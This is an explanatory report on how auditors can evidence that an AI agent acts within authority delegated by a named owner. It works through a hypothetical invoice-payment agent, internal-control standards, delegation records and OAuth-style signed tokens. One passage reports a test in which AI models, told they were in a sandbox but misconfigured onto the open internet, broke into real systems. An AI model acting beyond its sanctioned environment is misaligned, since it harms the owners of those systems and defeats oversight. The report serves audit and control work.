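# Audit evidence for the delegated authority of AI agents

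## What it means to say that an AI agent acts for a named owner

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions by calling tools. A chatbot drafts an email, while an agent also sends it and may then update the customer's record and issue the refund. COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting, finance and audit associations, describes agents in its guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) as performing "multi-step tasks with minimal human input". In its bookkeeping example, an agent pulls the ledger balances, runs the reconciliations, opens follow-up tasks for staff and compiles the results into a package for review.

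Organisations state in system documentation, in answers to customers' procurement questions and in incident reports that an agent acts for a named owner and within limits set by that owner. The owner is the person who is accountable for the agent, which acts on that person's behalf or with their permission. These terms come from the rules that companies wrote for their human staff.

### Authority and access

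A company typically keeps a table of approval limits. A team leader might be allowed to approve purchases up to 1,000 euros and a department head up to 50,000, while anything larger needs the signatures of two directors. The company's bank also holds a list of the people whose signatures it will accept. Each entry in the table or the list records delegated authority, which is power to act that one person has passed to another within stated limits and for a stated time, and which cannot exceed the power the first person holds.

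The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets rules for delegating authority in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, known as the Green Book. Under these rules, management delegates authority only as far as the organisation's objectives require. It also checks each delegation for segregation of duties, so that the person who authorises a payment does not also hold the money and keep the accounts. Senior staff may delegate tasks and authority, but they keep overall responsibility. When management hires an outside firm to run a process, the firm is accountable for its part, and management remains responsible for whether the controls work.

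GAO wrote these rules for people and contractors. Management holds staff accountable through appraisals and disciplinary action, but these don't work on software. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, a person has to answer for the mistake, so the authority the agent used must have come from someone who can be held accountable.

An agent can have access without authority. It can pay a bill as soon as an engineer connects it to the bank, whether or not anyone with the right to spend the money agreed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them out. The agent's task involves a single outside lawyer, but its settings let it email any address. An auditor can learn from those settings what the agent could do, but not who decided that it should be able to, or whether anyone did.

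### An example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, looks the supplier up on the list of approved suppliers and, if everything agrees, sends a payment instruction to the bank. It may pay only approved suppliers, up to 10,000 euros per invoice and 5 million euros per calendar month. Its owner is the head of accounts payable. The purchasing department keeps the supplier list, and the agent cannot edit it because it could then pay anyone by adding them to the list.

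From the start, the harness (the software that runs the agent and calls tools for it) logs what the agent does, and the bank keeps its own record of outgoing payments.

The limits still allow a large number of payments. If every invoice came to the full 10,000 euros, the agent could make 500 payments a month before reaching the ceiling. With an average invoice of 2,000 euros, it could make 2,500, or well over a hundred every working day. The head of accounts payable will not look at each one, since the agent is there so that she doesn't have to. Most of these payments therefore have her authority only through the permission she gave beforehand.

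### Six parts of the claim

Suppose the company states that this agent acts under the authority of the head of accounts payable. Six conditions must hold for that statement to be true of a given month. The list is a working breakdown for sorting evidence, and no standards body has issued it.

1. The agent that acted is the registered one. The company's register describes a particular model with particular tools and controls. If a supplier has since replaced the model, or a developer has added a tool, the entry describes an agent that no longer runs. Zhao's test for this is to match the identifiers in the records of a run (model, tool definitions, approval gate) against the versions in force.
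2. The owner is a current person who holds the authority and accepted the role. The head of accounts payable may have left in June with her name still in the register. She may have a personal limit of 5,000 euros, in which case she had no 10,000 to pass on. Or a project team may have entered her name without asking her.
3. The owner made a grant to this agent. A grant is the recorded act of giving an agent a permission, with its scope, its giver and its period. An engineer who switches on the bank connection to meet a launch date has given the agent access, and an owner's name typed into a form the following week does not turn that into her grant.
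4. The grant covers the action. A payment of 9,000 euros to a supplier outside the approved list falls outside it, and so does an 11,000-euro invoice from a supplier on the list. Harder cases turn on wording. A supplier who bills an 18,000-euro job as two invoices of 9,000 has kept within the limit as written, and perhaps not as the owner meant it.
5. The grant was in force at the time. It had begun, it had not run out and nobody had withdrawn it. An approval that the owner gives at three o'clock does not cover a payment that left at two.
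6. The records capture every action in the period, and every action conformed. The company's claim is about all the payments in the month, including any that its own log lacks.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A valid grant may have been issued to an earlier version of the agent, and a diligent owner may keep an incomplete log. The sources for this breakdown cover its parts unevenly. Zhao examines the agent's identity, the grant and the completeness of the records in some detail. The policy in that paper's worked case requires a signed-in person to approve each grant, but it does not test whether that person had the authority to give it. That test has to come from the older rules on delegation between people.

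Completeness differs from the rest because it concerns the whole month. An auditor can check the agent, the owner, the grant and its dates for a single payment, but checking the monthly ceiling requires a record of every payment that month. For example, the agent log might show payments of 4.9 million euros in March but omit fifteen payments of 8,000 euros each. Every omitted payment went to an approved supplier and stayed under 10,000 euros, but together they bring the true total to 5.02 million, above the ceiling. An auditor could not find the breach by examining only the logged payments.

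It also takes much less evidence to refute the company's claim than to support it. As Zhao shows, one action that reliably appears in the records as outside the policy contradicts a claim about every action. If the action broke the policy because no grant covered it, the record of grants must be complete to establish the breach. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no violating action went unrecorded.

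The six parts leave out whether a payment was wise, which is a separate question from whether it was authorized. An agent might stay within its grant while paying a forged invoice in an approved supplier's name, or act outside it by settling a genuine debt the day after the grant expired. The six parts also leave out the owner's state of mind. Zhao points out that a grant does not show what the person who approved it understood.

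### Who checks: the three lines

Larger organisations usually divide risk control among three groups, an arrangement the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) calls the Three Lines Model. The IIA published the current version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The first line is the business itself, which owns its risks and runs the controls. The second line consists of specialists, for example in risk management or compliance, who support and challenge the business. The third line, internal audit, gives the board independent assurance about the other two. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, ties that independence to internal audit's reporting to the board.

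In the example, the head of accounts payable is in the first line, along with the team that runs the agent. A risk function would set the standard for owners and question her on whether she meets it. Internal auditors would later test the claim independently.

The boundaries between the lines are less clear than the numbering suggests. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the 2026 revision, Norman Marks objects that the IIA defines the second line so broadly that it is hard to see who falls outside it. He gives the example of information security. Security teams advise and challenge the business, which is second-line work, but they also design and operate controls, which is first-line work. If the security team runs the authorization server, the system that issues an agent's grants, then it is assessing its own work when it says the grants are in order. An auditor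 would want that opinion from someone else as well, whichever line the organisation chart puts the team in.

### Design and operating effectiveness

All three lines deal with controls. Auditors assess whether a control would address the risk if everyone followed it (design effectiveness) and whether it worked throughout the period (operating effectiveness). Between these two, GAO adds a check on implementation, which is whether the control exists and management has put it into use.

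Suppose the company relies on a rule in its payment system that blocks any invoice above 10,000 euros submitted by the agent. The design is poor if the rule checks the amount before tax while the grant limits the amount including tax, because some payments over the limit will pass even when the rule works perfectly. Implementation has failed if the engineers set the rule up in the test system but not in the live one. Operation has failed if someone switched the rule off for four days at the end of March to clear a backlog, though the design may still be sound. According to GAO, a control cannot operate effectively unless it was first designed and implemented effectively.

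GAO judges a control's operating effectiveness by whether it ran at the relevant times, how consistently it ran, who or what applied it, and whether they applied it as designed. Under the same test, a control is deficient if the person who performs it lacks the necessary authority or competence, so naming an owner who has no power to approve 10,000 euros is a defect in the control as well as a mistake in the register. Management must also evaluate controls separately if substantially different ones were used at different times. This seldom matters much with ordinary accounting software, but COSO warns that the models and prompts behind generative AI change often. A company that replaced its agent's approval controls in February and again in May may have three control systems to assess for a single half-year, and good results from one are poor evidence about the next.

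Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), internal auditors may judge a control's design while planning, as a separate stage, or while testing how the control operates.

### What makes evidence good enough

These Standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the IIA's *The IPPF* page. Standard 14.1 requires internal auditors to gather relevant, reliable and sufficient information, and it defines each of those three terms.

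Relevant information is consistent with the audit's objectives, falls within its scope and contributes to its results. Reliable information is "factual and current". The IIA adds that information is more reliable when the auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, when other information corroborates it, and when it comes from a system with effective governance, risk management and control processes. Information is sufficient when it lets the auditors complete their evaluation and could enable "a prudent, informed, and competent person" to repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

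Audit evidence can easily be reliable without being relevant to the question at hand, or relevant without being very reliable. A statement that the auditor collects from the bank is about the most reliable evidence available on the March payments, but it is nearly useless for establishing whether the head of accounts payable ever accepted her role. Her signed acceptance form is relevant to that question but not to any payment. A screenshot of the agent's limits that her own team took and sent is relevant to design, but it is less reliable than the same settings read by the auditor in the live system.

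No fixed amount of evidence counts as sufficient. The IIA asks auditors to consider whether to test the whole population or a representative sample, and notes that software makes whole-population tests easier. For the invoice agent, a sample of 25 well-chosen payments might provide good evidence of whether it keeps to approved suppliers, but it cannot show whether the agent stayed within its limit of 5 million euros for the month. When auditors cannot obtain relevant evidence, they must decide whether to report its absence as a finding.

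Under Standard 14.1, evidence is more reliable when it comes from an independent source, but independence is not required, and a well-run internal system also makes evidence more reliable. An auditor could therefore cite the same paragraph to justify relying on the company's own log or to justify getting evidence from the bank.

### Three views of the core evidence

On one view, the core evidence is a written record of who owns the agent, what limits apply and who reviews them. COSO's guidance calls for a named owner for each tool. On a second view, the core evidence is signed delegation credentials, which are digital grants that another system can check before it lets the agent act. Zhao cites South and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that agents need authenticated delegation so that others can verify who authorised them. Zhao's own paper takes a third view and gives most weight to records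 kept by someone other than the agent's operator, such as a mail gateway's delivery log or, for the invoice agent, the bank's statement. People who hold one of these views can accept the others' documents as useful, but they disagree about whether an agent's own log can show that it is complete, even if every entry has a valid signature, and whether a recorded click on "approve" shows that the owner authorised the action. They also disagree about whether existing standards and laws, including the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, already settle how much evidence is enough.

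## The case for written ownership and control records

People who treat written records as the core evidence argue that an auditor first needs the record of the decision that gave the agent its authority. A log lists what the agent did, but to find out whether the agent had permission, the auditor must compare the log with a written record of the delegation.

Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier 9,000 euros. The log records the amount, the supplier and the time, but an auditor can't tell whether the payment was within the agent's limit without knowing whether the head of accounts payable set that limit at 10,000 euros or at 5,000. The agent's token, a digital credential that carries its grant to the payment system, is not reliable evidence of the limit, because an engineer might have copied its settings from another project with a ceiling of 50,000 euros. Every payment up to 50,000 would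 then pass the technical check, and an auditor who used the token as the standard would find no exceptions, even though the ceiling was at least five times the limit the owner set.

Excess access of this kind seems to be common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. More than half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. The survey asked for opinions and did not measure permissions, and its sponsor sells access management for agents. Still, if the answers are roughly right, an agent's access does not reliably show what anyone decided it should be allowed to do.

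Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, also separates authority from access, using customer billing as an example. The agent has authority to send a standard reply about an invoice but never to waive a fee without human approval. Its "permissioning" covers technical access, such as the right to change account fields. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, similarly states that the problem of how an organisation can delegate authority to an automated system and stay accountable for it is "not primarily technical. It is organizational."

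The same playbook defines authority as the permissions granted to act, "such as read, write, execute", plus the power to represent or bind the organisation. The first part of that definition is close to Holmström's permissioning. A team that followed it carelessly could fill in the authority section of its paperwork by copying the agent's settings, and the document would then match the settings even if the owner had decided something different.

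Written records make an agent's authority easier to test, though the authority can exist without them. If the head of accounts payable tells the agent's team in a meeting what the agent may pay, her decision is real. But six months later, an auditor would have only the recollections of the people in the room, some of whom might have reason to remember a higher limit than she set.

### What each document proves

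An agent register lists the agents that the organisation knows it runs. COSO asks for an inventory in which each use of generative AI has an owner, an objective, data sources, a model and a criticality rating, along with version and change logs. An entry proves that someone had recorded the agent and named an owner by a certain date, but not that the owner agreed. COSO's sample entry for a tool that extracts data from invoices gives the owner as "AP Ops", a department, so it does not identify a person whom an auditor could ask about accepting the role.

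A register also does not prove that no other agents exist. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. While 68% reported high confidence in their view of the agents they run, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least half reported both high confidence and such a discovery. Token Security, which sells agent-discovery software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register, while 32% relied on records that were not real-time. Risk functions therefore reconcile the register with other systems before relying on it.

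A delegation letter comes closest to recording the decision to delegate. It sets out who gives the authority, to which agent, for which actions, up to what limit and for how long. The auditor can use the authority matrix, the company's table of approval limits, to check that the signer had that much authority to pass on. Many companies already have an authority matrix. A study by the accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance found that nearly 90% of organisations have a delegation-of-authority policy, though the content varied and training was often insufficient. Neither the letter nor the matrix proves that any system enforces the limit, or that the agent now running is the one named in the letter.

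Holmström proposes a fuller version, the "delegation contract", an internal record rather than a legal agreement. It covers the agent's purpose, its permissions, the evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and hand over to a person, its degree of autonomy, and the rules for renewing approval. The three tiers of autonomy allow an agent to advise, to act when preset checks are satisfied, or to complete a defined class of routine actions without prior approval. Moving an agent up a tier requires a new authorisation. An invoice agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release may run on the same software as one that sends them, but authorisation for the first does not cover the second.

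A responsibility chart assigns people to decisions, usually by marking who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed (RACI). COSO wants a chart like this for assets such as prompts and the datasets an AI system retrieves from. The World Economic Forum wants every deployment to have named owners for defining the agent's scope, granting and expanding its authority, accepting the risk, supervising consequential events and approving material changes. A responsibility chart shows who was supposed to make each decision, but not whether that person made it.

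A chart that covers only technical access can also omit the person whose spending authority the agent uses. When Baron asked which team mainly decides how agents get access to systems, 28% of respondents chose security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% identity management, while another 9% reported no clear owner. The head of accounts payable works in none of those teams.

An AI policy sets rules for all agents, such as requiring each to have a human owner. It proves that management adopted the rule and gives the auditor a standard to apply, but it is not evidence about any particular agent. In Baron's survey, 64% of respondents agreed that their policies explicitly distinguish agents from human users, but only 32% said they could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

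A risk acceptance is a signed record that someone knew of a risk and decided to bear it. The head of accounts payable might sign one acknowledging that nobody will look at individual payments under 10,000 euros. That record is better evidence of what she understood than an unexplained approval. But it does not grant an agent authority, because accepting the risk of a payment process is a separate decision from permitting a particular agent to run it. Acceptances also go out of date. COSO asks companies to reassess risk before a significant change to a model or its prompts affects operations, so an acceptance signed before such a change may no longer hold.

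In a periodic attestation, an agent's owner states, perhaps every quarter, that she still owns the agent and that its limits are still right. This is good evidence that the owner is a current employee who knows about the role, because an outdated name on the record will produce no signature. It is weaker evidence about the agent, because she is reporting on her own diligence and may be signing for forty agents at once. Attestations in March and June can also miss a tool that a developer added in April and removed in May. Holmström's contract deals with this by requiring new approval after specific events, including a model update, a new integration, an incident or a change in how often staff override the agent.

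All of these documents could be in perfect order while the agent's log omits payments.

### What COSO expects for agents

COSO's guidance, released on 23 February 2026, applies the five components and 17 principles of its 2013 internal control framework to generative AI, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). Under Principle 3, on structure, authority and responsibility, each tool should have a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risk profile and controls, and has the authority to make necessary changes. If the head of accounts payable cannot get the engineers to lower the agent's limit, she does not meet this standard.

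However, Principle 3 requires authority only over the tool. An IT manager who can reconfigure the invoice agent but cannot approve a supplier payment could satisfy it. An auditor testing delegated authority also has to check the owner's spending authority.

COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight capability types:

1. Data extraction and ingestion, such as taking details from customers' emails.
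2. Data transformation and integration, such as applying standard product categories.
3. Automated transaction processing and reconciliation, such as matching supplier invoices to purchase orders.
4. Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution, in which agents carry out tasks with several steps.
5. Judgment, forecasting and insight generation, such as predicting demand.
6. AI-powered monitoring and continuous review, such as scanning sensor data for signs of equipment failure.
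7. Knowledge retrieval and summarisation, such as condensing a new regulation.
8. Human–AI collaboration, such as a programmer reviewing code that the AI wrote.

Appendix B of the guidance lists controls, metrics and artefacts for each type. Those for type 4, which the appendix renames "workflow orchestration and dynamic process management", are below.

| Heading | What COSO lists for type 4 |
|---|---|
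| Control environment | Assign process stewards; define who must approve changes to autonomous flows |
| Risk assessment | Test routing on unusual cases; look for segregation-of-duties conflicts that AI decisions create |
| Control activities | Simulate routing changes before release; require several people to approve configuration changes; display the reason for each routing |
| Information and communication | Notify stakeholders when routing logic changes; keep clear channels for disputes |
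| Monitoring | Audit routing outcomes for compliance; analyse overrides and escalations |
| Metrics | Share of auto-approved transactions within the rules; override and escalation rates; number of segregation-of-duties conflicts |
| Artefacts | Routing rulebook; simulation test results; change approvals; user notifications |

Routing means deciding which step, system or person comes next. COSO's list of type 4 artefacts suits an agent that moves work between people. COSO's example is an agent that assigns audit papers to reviewers and sends one to a junior employee because of a wrong expertise tag. COSO describes artefacts as tangible evidence and reference materials that show that a control exists and works. Yet for an agent that spends money, the list has two large gaps, because it includes no record of who granted the agent its authority and no log of its actions.

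COSO calls the appendix illustrative and fills part of the gap elsewhere in its guidance. For type 3, it asks companies to define by role who may post transactions to the accounts, and to keep full audit trails for unattended entries. Under Principle 11, on technology controls, it suggests keeping logs of prompts, outputs and model versions where the impact is significant. COSO recognises that one workflow can combine several types, and the invoice agent belongs to both type 3 and type 4. An auditor who worked only from the type 4 list could collect every artefact on it without seeing a grant of authority or a payment.

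The first metric also depends on a complete record. An agent whose log omits payments could score 100% in a month when it went over its ceiling.

### From a control statement to technical evidence

A company that follows Principle 3 will probably have a sentence like "A named owner approves the agent's access" in its policy. This is a control statement, a written description of what the organisation does to limit a risk. An auditor cannot test it as it stands because it doesn't specify which owner, what access, when she approves it or what happens if she doesn't. Technical evidence consists of system records and test results that show what somebody configured or what happened. The table shows the sentence rewritten for the invoice agent at the three stages where GAO checks a control. The dates and numbers are hypothetical.

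| Stage | The statement rewritten | Artefact that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Before the authorization server issues a grant to the agent, the head of accounts payable, who may approve payments up to 10,000 euros, must approve its scope and end date in the access-request system. | The adopted procedure, read alongside the authority matrix |
| Configuration | On 31 March the live server refuses any grant to the agent that lacks her approval, and the grant in force has the limits she approved. | Settings that the auditor reads in the live server, plus the server's refusal of a test request that has no approval |
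| Operation | From 1 January to 31 March the server issued four grants to the agent. She approved each one, with the same scope, before it took effect. | The server's complete list of grants for the quarter, matched to her approvals by scope and time |

A document is the right evidence at the design stage, because the auditor can read the procedure and find its gaps. For instance, it might not cover weeks when the head of accounts payable is away, or it might let a developer add a tool without asking her again. Only the operating statement covers the whole quarter, while the configuration statement is true of one day. A single grant made without prior approval would refute the operating statement.

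Even a complete list of grants can miss some of an agent's access. An engineer might have given the agent a bank password without going through the authorization server. Every grant would match an approval, but the agent would also have access that nobody approved.

COSO applies a similar distinction to financial reporting. It treats management as relying on AI when the system's output is part of the evidence that a control works, for example when a manager approves accounting entries after looking only at the AI's matches. The company should then document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, resolve the exceptions and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. COSO allows less evidence where a person repeats the matching independently. The invoice agent is meant to save people from repeating that work, so the fuller requirement fits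 it better.

### The objection that documents describe intentions

The consultancy Bain dismisses most existing controls on generative AI as "documents and meetings" that do not scale to hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. It wants the platform that runs the agents to enforce the rules, because the platform applies a rule to every agent every time. *The AI Security Gap*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, argues along related lines that the issue is whether people can carry out a control when they are short of time and the business depends on the system, and rarely whether a control statement exists.

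ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) gives this objection some support. In the survey, 38% of respondents reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none. Yet 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting one down. The 56% must include some respondents with a policy, since only 25% reported having none.

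Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) surveyed 950 business leaders and found that nearly three in four organisations give agents access to their data and processes, while 20% have a tested plan for responding to an AI failure. It also found that 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days. Mitchell (2026), in *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure*, reports more optimistic results from 525 professionals in the United States: 57% had a formal policy and 74% believed they were ready for an AI audit, though only 27% called their programmes fully mature. The questions differ, and "strong confidence" is a higher bar than "ready". Both audit figures measure what respondents believed, so they are weak evidence that any organisation would pass.

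IBM's annual study of data breaches covers only organisations that have suffered a breach. Of the 602 in the 2026 edition, 32% had an AI policy, 29% ran regular audits for unapproved AI and 25% did adversarial testing, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). Having a policy was about as rare among these organisations as auditing for unapproved AI. The sample is not statistical, and the data are self-reported.

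Audits for unapproved AI may have become more common, although ComplexDiscovery presents the 29% as a fall from 34% the year before. IBM (2025) gave the 34% as a share of organisations that had a policy, and only 37% of that year's sample had one. On that reading, the 2025 figure comes to about 13% of all the breached organisations. None of these figures measures how many companies compare an approved agent's actions with its owner's grant, which is a different test from searching for unapproved AI.

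A case from AI testing illustrates the objection. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) described cybersecurity tests whose prompts stated that its Claude models were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, where they broke into real systems. Anyone who had checked only the prompts would have concluded that the models could not reach those systems.

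### Why the documents are still necessary

A written record is poor proof of what a system did, but it gives auditors a standard for judging the system's behavior. A setting is a misconfiguration only if it differs from what someone intended. COSO gives this reason when it asks companies to document an agent's expected routing logic "so deviations are detectable".

The reply also counters Bain's preference for rules in the platform. A payment platform will enforce a ceiling of 50,000 euros as reliably as one of 10,000. If the engineers entered the wrong ceiling, the platform applies it to every agent every time, and only a record of the owner's decision exposes the mistake.

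That record can be an approval stored in the platform instead of a letter. If the head of accounts payable opens the rule there, reads the limit and approves it under her own name before it takes effect, her approval, stored with the rule, is the written delegation. The case for documents depends on a recorded decision by someone with the power to make it, and a rule written in code can record that decision as well as a signed page can.

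Some records are too vague, or written too late, to serve as a criterion. Almost no payment could breach a limit of "reasonable supplier payments". A letter dated 1 March cannot show what was authorised in March if someone wrote it on 20 April, after seeing the payments. The World Economic Forum addresses both problems by asking for a written authorisation for each deployment before release, with its scope, controls, accountable owners and a schedule for renewal. An auditor would still want to know who could edit the file afterwards, because a team that can change both the limit and the date can make any payment look authorised.

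A document in a company's files also has a practical limit. The bank that receives the agent's payment instruction cannot see those files, so it cannot check the owner's letter before it sends the money.

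## The case for signed delegation credentials

The bank could check the owner's permission if the agent sent proof of it with every payment instruction. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone dealing with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action it attempts. A signed credential allows this because the bank can check the signature without seeing the company's files. The bank can also do this before the money leaves, whereas an auditor who compares payments with a delegation letter may find unauthorized ones weeks later.

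South and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why a service needs to recognise when an agent is logging in. A doctor's text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent everything a doctor may see, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat about missing information. If the login had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have flagged the video for human review.

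### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose the head of accounts payable gives the invoice agent her own bank login. The bank's record for March might show 2,450 payments in her name. If she made six of them by hand while the agent was down, nobody could tell from the record which six. This is impersonation, in which an agent acts under a person's identity and the service cannot distinguish the two.

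*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025) reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. The paper, written by specialists for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, recommends delegation instead. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity, and its credential names both the agent and the person it acts for. The bank's record would then show the invoice agent acting for the head of accounts payable on 2,444 payments, and only her name on the other six.

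*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to swap one token for another, and it covers tokens for both delegation and impersonation. An auditor therefore has to check the tokens or the resulting log entries to see which one a company used. Agents that click through a website as a person would are harder to audit. According to South, they bypass the controls on programmatic access, and services find it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's.

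### An OAuth delegation, step by step

The OAuth 2.0 standard lets a traveller give an online calendar access to her airline bookings without sharing her airline password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), applies the standard to agents. If the bank accepts tokens from the company's authorization server, this would work as follows for the invoice agent.

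1. The owner consents. The agent's software sends the head of accounts payable to the authorization server's page in her browser. She signs in, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, reads what access the agent wants and approves it.
2. The authorization server records a grant with her identity, the agent's identity, the scope and the period. It returns a code to the agent, which cannot pay anyone with it.
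3. The agent redeems the code. It proves its identity to the server with its own credential, and the server issues an access token. The owner's password never reaches the agent.
4. The agent sends the bank a payment instruction together with the token. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the token is meant for the bank, has not expired and covers the payment. If the token is in a form the bank cannot read, the bank asks the authorization server about it.
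5. The bank accepts or refuses the instruction and logs its decision with both identities. It should log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token, because a thief could reuse a live token copied from a log.

If the bank requires a token from its own authorization server, the agent exchanges the company's token for a grant that the bank's server accepts, then uses the grant to get a second token.

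The first step is weak if the consent page names only the software product and not the agent. The head of accounts payable might approve "Payments Platform" without knowing which of its five agents would receive access. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes naming the specific agent in the consent request and requiring that agent to authenticate when it collects the token. The draft expired on 26 February 2026.

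In ordinary OAuth, the authorization server signs the token. South and colleagues propose that the agent's owner sign it instead. Their design uses a token that identifies the owner, another that identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits, and a delegation token that refers to both and carries the owner's signature. A server's signature shows that the server issued the token. An administrator with enough control over the server could issue one without asking the owner, but would need her key to forge her signature.

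### What each field of a token supports

Below is an example token for the invoice agent. A real token would also name its issuer, include a signature and give the expiry time as a count of seconds.

```
{
  "sub":   "head-of-accounts-payable",
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-agent-3" },
  "scope": "create-supplier-payment max-10000-eur",
  "aud":   "bank-payment-service",
  "exp":   "2026-03-12 10:15 UTC"
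}
```

| Field | Meaning | Which of the six parts of the claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | The person for whom the agent acts | Part 2, but only by naming the owner. It does not show that she still holds the post or has 10,000 euros of authority to pass on |
| act (actor) | The agent | Part 1, provided that the identifier changes when someone changes the agent |
| sub and act together | This person delegated to this agent | Part 3, if the server's record shows that she consented |
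| scope | What the agent may do | Part 4 |
| aud (audience) | The service that may accept the token | Part 4, because the token is no use at another bank |
| exp (expiry) | When the token stops working | Part 5, unless somebody withdrew the grant earlier |

No field in the token supports part 6, the completeness of the records, because a token relates only to the requests that carry it. The example token also omits two of the owner's limits, which another system has to enforce. It does not list the approved suppliers, and it cannot show how much of the monthly 5 million euros the agent has already spent.

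Auditors will not always find the agent in the "act" field. Kasselman and colleagues put it in "client_id", while South mentions "azp" as an alternative. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing specifications supply "act" but don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. Searching the logs for one field name could therefore miss a whole class of agents.

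### The IETF draft on agent identity

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions that a company could spread over several products. The last version under its original title is dated 6 July 2026. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads had adopted the draft and replaced it with a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the original draft's status page. The new document is still a draft, and the IETF allows people to cite drafts only as "work in progress", so an auditor could borrow a test from it but could not report a company for breaching it.

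In the July version, every agent must have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of that identity, and a credential that proves the agent controls that identifier. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an Anthropic draft that builds on AIMS, adds that nobody may reassign an identifier. If a company reused the name "invoice-agent-3" for a new agent in May, the old agent's log from March would appear to describe the new one.

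An agent can also change while its identifier stays the same. If a developer added a tool, for example, every token would still look right. Kasselman and colleagues partly address this by having the system assess the agent's software and configuration before it issues or renews a credential. They leave the assessment method to each company, so an auditor has to find out whether a company's method would detect a new tool.

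The draft separates access that a person delegates from access that an agent obtains for itself. When a person delegates access, the owner goes through the consent steps above and the token identifies her. When an agent obtains its own access, it authenticates to the authorization server and receives a token on its own behalf, without any person approving that request. This suits an invoice agent that runs at night, but the token doesn't identify a human owner. The bank can tell which agent is paying and what it may do, but the link to the head of accounts payable exists only in the company's register and delegation letter, so the token alone does not prove the owner's authority.

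Shared agents fit neither case well. If three managers with different approval limits share one invoice agent, each payment should be subject to the limit of the manager who requested it. South found no popular protocol that supports an agent working for several people with different permissions.

Kasselman and colleagues also set a minimum for audit records, which must be tamper-evident. Each deployment has to record:

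- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system for whom it acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action it requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time, and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal or reduction of access, and the cause.

With these fields, an auditor could establish that the invoice agent asked to make a payment for the head of accounts payable at 10:04 and that the bank allowed it. However, the required minimum does not expressly include the amount, the supplier, the version of the grant or the outcome, so a log could meet it and still leave the auditor unable to check the payment against the limit of 10,000 euros. The draft recommends, but does not require, that operators be able to reconstruct a complete task, including the resulting actions.

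### How authority passes to a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent matches the invoices itself and hands the payments to two sub-agents, one for domestic and one for foreign suppliers. Each sub-agent needs its own token, and the bank needs to trace each token back to the head of accounts payable. At each handover, the scope should shrink to what the next agent needs. The sub-agent for domestic suppliers might receive permission to pay only those suppliers, up to 2,000 euros, for the next ten minutes.

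South describes two ways for an agent to give a sub-agent narrower authority. With token exchange, the invoice agent sends its token to the authorization server and requests a narrower one for the sub-agent. The server can refuse a request that exceeds the original grant and can record the handover, but every handover requires a call to the server. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent adds the restrictions itself without contacting the server, and cryptography prevents the sub-agent from removing them. This is faster, but the server has no record of its own that the sub-agent exists, so an auditor would have to find the sub-agents from the tokens that reached the bank.

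Narrowing each token's permissions does not protect a limit that several agents share. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates to two purchasing agents, and each may buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Similarly, if both payment sub-agents inherit the monthly ceiling of 5 million euros, they could together pay 10 million using only valid tokens.

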